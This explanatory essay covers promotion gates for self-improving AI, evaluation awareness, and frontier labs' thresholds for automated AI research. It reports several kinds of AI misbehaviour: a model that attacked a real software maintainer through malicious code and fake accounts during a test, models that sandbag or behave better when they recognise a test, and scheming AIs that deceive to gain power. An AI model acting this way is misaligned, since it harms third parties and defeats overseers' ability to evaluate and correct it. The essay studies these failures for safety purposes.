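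The system therefore still depends on a fixed test, though one for evaluators. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this anchor limits the evaluators to what it can already measure. The search also uses the anchor repeatedly for selection, which risks overfitting to it.

### An AI judge inside the gate

A gate can also use an AI judge to inspect the change itself. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate agents to do the tasks, grade them, propose changes to the harness and gate those changes. The gate agent compares each change with the tasks that the harness had failed, to check whether the change simply writes in the answers. It also counts the worked examples added to the prompt. A change that passes must then improve results on the current batch of tasks without lowering them on recent batches. HarnessEvolve was more accurate than earlier methods on all five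 benchmarks, but that comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the inspection contributed.

Separate agents provide separate evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five checks each miss a certain flaw one time in five. If the misses are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if the same model performs all five checks and doesn't understand why the flaw matters in one case in 20, all five will miss it at least that often.

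A company can calibrate a judge before relying on it. It could run the judge on 80 old changes whose effect on held-out invoices it already knows, half of them overfitted and half real improvements. If the judge rejects 30 of the overfitted changes and four of the good ones, the company can expect it to reject about three-quarters of overfitted changes and about one in ten good ones. The company should use changes that played no part in writing the judge's instructions, or the judge will look more accurate than it is.

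The judge's verdict can also depend on what information it is given. Suppose a change tells the program to read the second total on invoices from one supplier. If the judge also sees the invoice that the program got wrong, the change looks like a sensible repair. A judge that sees only the change is more likely to check whether the rule makes sense for invoices in general. But looking for copied answers requires the failed tasks, as in HarnessEvolve, so it seems better to run the two checks separately.

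Running the code can sometimes replace the judge's opinion. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) improves agents that write secure software. Unit tests measure whether the code works, and exploits that the agent can't see measure whether it is secure. The system compares harnesses by the lower of their two scores, selects the one with the highest, and uses held-out tasks only to check the result.

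### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model may sandbag, meaning it deliberately performs worse than it can. An ordinary promotion gate rewards high scores, so it rejects a candidate that sandbags. Sandbagging matters more in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score lets the model through. A model can also get through a safety test by behaving better than it usually does.

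An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to tell what a model would do outside a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected to the cybersecurity test it was taking. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. The model's reasoning often described the maintainer as simulated.

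*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

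With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

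A gate that relies on asking a successor what it would do can therefore pass a model that does the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this explanation.

Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. A monitor that accepts the model's reasoning without checking it could make the same mistake.

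### Better behaviour or better recognition

Newer models did better in these tests, but it isn't clear why. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for Järviniemi and colleagues to analyse. After reading its reasoning, they thought it might have improved partly because it was more aware that someone could be testing its alignment. Models that notice this generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

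Anthropic ran its own simulation with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both did harm substantially less often than Mythos 5, and they did it only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether training or awareness explains the improvement. Both may contribute, and these experiments cannot separate them.

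More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work as coding assistants at an AI laboratory. The models could not reliably distinguish records of these simulations from records of real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. This is better evidence than finding no sabotage in a test the models could easily recognise. But UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which the method might not catch.

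### What a pass still shows

Suppose a model never does harm when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *q* of the tests. Only the other tests say anything about its ordinary behaviour. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm rises from about 3/*n* to

3 / ((1 − *q*)*n*)

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no bound. The company also has to estimate *q*, usually from what the model writes in its reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

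Test awareness can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose the incumbent does harm in 2% of ordinary tasks and recognises 20% of tests, while the candidate does harm in 4% and recognises 80%. If both avoid harm whenever they recognise a test, the measured rates are 1.6% for the incumbent and 0.8% for the candidate, so the gate promotes a model that is twice as harmful in ordinary tasks. Over many generations, such a gate would favour models that are good at recognising tests.

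Recognising a test doesn't supply the answers, so a model that solves difficult problems under sound conditions has still shown that it can solve them. Passing a safety test shows that the model can behave as its developers want when it thinks they are watching. That offers some reassurance if the company will also monitor the model's real work, but very little if it won't.

Failures are more informative than passes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model called its environment simulated, because Mythos 5 was wrong about the real maintainer, and some models state that they are in a simulation even during real use. A gate that discarded such failures would miss the kind of behaviour that led to the July incident.

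### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can check the equations or consider whether its authors are competent and honest. Most people do both. We trust a colleague's proof partly because we have read it and partly because we believe the colleague was trying to get it right.

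The invoice company can test a single program by evaluating an output, but deciding whether to promote a new proposer largely means evaluating a process, because the proposer will go on to write programs that nobody has seen. Carlsmith treats this as a question of generalisation, meaning whether an AI that does well where people can check its work will also do well where they can't. Experiments on the AI's behaviour and methods for examining its internal workings can both provide evidence.

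The two kinds of evidence can make up for each other. If a company has good reason to trust the process, it can accept outputs it can check only roughly. People usually have this kind of evidence about human colleagues but much less about AI systems, so they have to evaluate an AI's outputs more thoroughly. Other AI systems can help, for example by breaking the work into smaller pieces that people can check, but it is unclear how much this can help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way.

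Scheming makes both evaluations harder. A scheming AI, as Carlsmith uses the term, seeks power that people don't want it to have and may deceive them to get it. It could behave well in the experiments meant to show how it generalises, which weakens the evidence about the process. The evaluation of outputs then has to compensate for that weaker evidence and detect deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes. Even a perfect check of the outputs wouldn't show whether the AI had withheld better work. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and hopes that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research won't be either. If they are, Carlsmith would prefer a different plan, such as slowing AI development, and regards getting research out of schemers as a dangerous temporary measure at best.

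### Starting with problems that people can measure

Carlsmith responds to these difficulties by proposing to automate the most easily checked research first. Some research aims to improve a single number, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test an idea by experiment or check its mathematics. Research that Carlsmith calls conceptual, such as developing an overall safety strategy, is harder to judge because people can only think and argue about it, and they often still disagree.

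Much alignment research belongs to the first two kinds. The agents that developed training methods for ten specific faults in small models were doing such work, and the researchers could check the results with hidden benchmarks. Carlsmith argues that large amounts of automated experimental research would also make the conceptual part easier to automate. Automated researchers could test many ways of supervising AI, study how models generalise and develop better tools for detecting scheming. People would then be better able to judge work that they can't test directly.

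Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no AI is scheming. In their model, Agent N and human researchers together study how to align the next model, Agent N+1, then estimate the overall probability that it is not scheming, given the evidence. Much of this work involves tasks that have no clear criteria and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. The agents' research can therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and more experiments won't necessarily expose them.

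Carlsmith partly accepts this, since any safety case requires someone to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement about risk. The disagreement is mainly over how much of that conceptual work needs AI help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a safe automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If that is right, people can use AI for the experiments and still make the final assessment themselves. If it's wrong, Agent N will help to judge its own successor on the questions where people are least able to notice its mistakes, and its success on measurable problems will be weak evidence that its judgement is sound. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to let AI systems automate the measurable work but require people who don't depend on the incumbent for their tests, including some from outside the company, to assess each successor.

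## Thresholds fixed in advance for frontier models

The invoice company's gate decides which program to keep. AI companies also set capability thresholds for whole models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A team that wants its program promoted may be tempted to count a doubtful answer as correct. Crossing a capability threshold brings extra costs, so a company may instead be tempted to treat doubtful evidence about its model as reassuring.

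The most important threshold for promotion gates is the one for automating AI research, because a model that reaches it could do much of the work of designing and testing its successors.

### Three definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to reach this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

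- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

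Doubling the pace of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year training compute triples and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves. Together they act like a 9-fold increase in compute. Two such years act like an 81-fold increase, which a company that has doubled its pace gets in one year.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such work took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework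 has one level for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed that counts | Twice the baseline | Five times the 2024 pace (Critical) | Substantially above historical rates |
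| Evidence | Trends, forecasts and arguments, with no fixed test | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies as a check | Tests meant to give early warning |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | More security research, monitoring and alignment testing | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a written case that the risk is acceptable |
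| When it applies | Covers internal models and even expected ones | High: before deployment. Critical: during development | Before large-scale internal use as well as release |

A company whose models improved at three times the old pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold for speed but short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. This comparison holds only for the versions named, because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

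### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Once the threshold is passed, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. It will publish reports on this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert body. None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training, or to keep a model out of internal use until the safeguards are ready.

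Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should argue convincingly that even state-backed attackers and its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. By then AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so the developer should also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, though some of its commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

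Earlier versions were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is serious, but competition was also the most predictable pressure on the original commitment, and Anthropic yielded to it.

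### Measuring a doubling

The definition of dramatic acceleration contains a number, which METR tried to check as an outside evaluator between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

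Its main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, the evidence is too weak to prove either that the rate had doubled or that it had not. The definition does not specify who must prove what, or with how much confidence.

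The estimate also depends on which data are used and how they are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. An outsider who could test only released models might therefore conclude that the company was further from the threshold than it was.

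METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's definition doesn't require AI to produce the whole doubling, so AI's contribution would still count as a substantial part.

A different objection is that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that they mostly contain tasks with answers a computer can check, and that developers train their models specifically on such tasks. In an experiment Salvaggio cites, agents given research questions from unpublished human papers could build the software for a study but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach had failed. METR itself limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Still, writing and testing code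 is a large part of AI research and fairly easy to check, so faster progress on those tasks can speed up research even if judgement lags behind.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material. Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working, a calculation that Anthropic's example of an ordinary year can illustrate.

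To double the pace, the yearly gain must rise from 9-fold to 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*C*). If the two matter equally, a simple model is

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With the same supply of experimental compute, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

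The result depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same threefold speed-up would take only about 4.8 times the labour. Staff estimates are also weak support, because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. But with either exponent, research work speeds up far more than twofold before overall progress doubles. A company that waits for the doubling will therefore have relied heavily on AI researchers for some time. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, may be sensible.

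### Deciding before the data arrive

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more. A sharp threshold gives a company a reason to care whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.00, even though the difference is unimportant.

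METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A promotion test should require proof that the candidate is better, but for a danger threshold it seems wiser to make the developer prove that the model is still below it. Under that rule, the July evidence would have been enough to trigger the new safeguards.

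Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a document for its stock-market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the declaration was about a trend rather than any single model.

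A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmarks show acceleration only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration in time before. If the pace of progress has doubled and a company waits six months for clear data, it makes a year's worth of ordinary progress during the wait. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's decision. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not publish. Companies may also have an incentive to play up their progress rather than play it down, since investors may like to hear that research is speeding up.

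### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a simpler measure, pretraining loss. It shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning (RL). A standard form is log-perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token *i* | the tokens before it)

A lower log-perplexity means that the model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a log-perplexity of 1.39, and one that gives every correct token 50% has 0.69. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on this and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone.

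Log-perplexity can clearly show a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Their log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

A limit on pretraining loss does not account for later training, so it can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. On a general capability scale, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

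Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then improve their models very quickly once the limit was lifted.

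Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this stored-up progress an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They also think RL and other later training might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. A developer could also cheat by training its model to give certain tokens a very low probability. If tokens containing the letter Z make up one in 1,000 tokens of the test text, giving each of them a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ adds about 0.1 to the log-perplexity while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary changes in training.

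Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think it would gain time even if the stored progress were released later, and they consider a number harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. The limit would work much better alongside a capability check after all training is complete, since loss alone would not reflect another jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

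### Assessors inside the companies

Any such limit is credible only if someone from outside can see the internal data. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic has also published its own measurements of how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded assessors from several organisations will monitor such figures, verify safety practices and report incidents.

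In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. The report relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dramatically before fully automating it.

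However, the limits on publication are serious. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions affected them. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but can't repeat its reasoning. One remedy would be to let a second body see the full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

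### What the state laws require

Three American states have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's similar law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

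None of the three sets a test score or a rate of progress at which a developer must stop. The numbers in them mainly determine who has to comply and how quickly. California's law requires developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and what thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, but developers choose those thresholds themselves. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Quietly making an exception is therefore riskier, but a developer can still openly back away from its commitments, as Anthropic did in February.

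SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that may already be going out of date. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, because better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress. If Kaplan counts operations the way the law does, including those used in later training, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside the definition.

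### Medical software with an approved plan

The predetermined change control plan, discussed earlier under drift in medical software, is an example of thresholds approved by an outside body. The plan includes the criteria that each update must meet, and the FDA approves them along with the device. The maker can then release any update that stays within the plan and meets the criteria.

Suppose a program finds 90% of lung tumours on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fresh set of 2,000 images and raises no more false alarms. A version that finds 89% can't be released under the plan, however good the maker thinks it is. A version that also looks for heart disease is outside the plan and would normally need a new application.

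Because the FDA has agreed to the criteria, the device maker can't lower them on its own after a disappointing test, as an AI company can with a voluntary framework. But the plan works because the device has a defined purpose and the maker can say in advance what will change. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a regulator would find it hard to approve criteria that nobody can write yet. The approach looks more practical for parts of a frontier system, such as a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, than for the whole model.

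### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

The main argument for fixed thresholds is that a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to continue, and a threshold set in advance makes those reasons harder to accept. Outsiders can also check whether the company followed it. The main argument for relying on judgement instead is that nobody knows which measurement will reveal the danger. A fixed loss threshold would have missed the capabilities RL added to o3, and a compute threshold can miss a model that uses a better algorithm.

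Anthropic's record supports both sides. Using its own judgement let it act on a forecast in November, when a rule based on observed data might not have triggered for months. It also let the company describe 1.97 as less than 2 in August. Anthropic's fixed commitment to pause did not bind it because the company could remove its own rule, so who can change a threshold matters more than whether it is written down.

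Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, focuses on how the research is organised. It tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and to identify the configurations that need stronger safeguards. A proposer that only rewrites the invoice reader looks routine. One that designs its own replacement, writes the tests for it and promotes it without human approval would need stronger safeguards whatever its benchmark scores. Auditors could check these facts in access records without estimating a rate of progress, and the distinction would still apply as models improved. However, the distinction could mislead auditors if a person formally approved every successor but never rejected one.

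These approaches can work together if judgement is used only to add caution. A company could be free to declare a threshold crossed early, as Anthropic did, but need an outside body's agreement to raise the threshold or to declare that a model is below it after a disputed test. This resembles how the FDA treats an approved plan, and it would still allow for unforeseen dangers. It would also slow some harmless models, and a single developer that accepted it could fall behind competitors that didn't. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate. No such body yet exists for frontier AI in the United States, so each company can still loosen its own limits.
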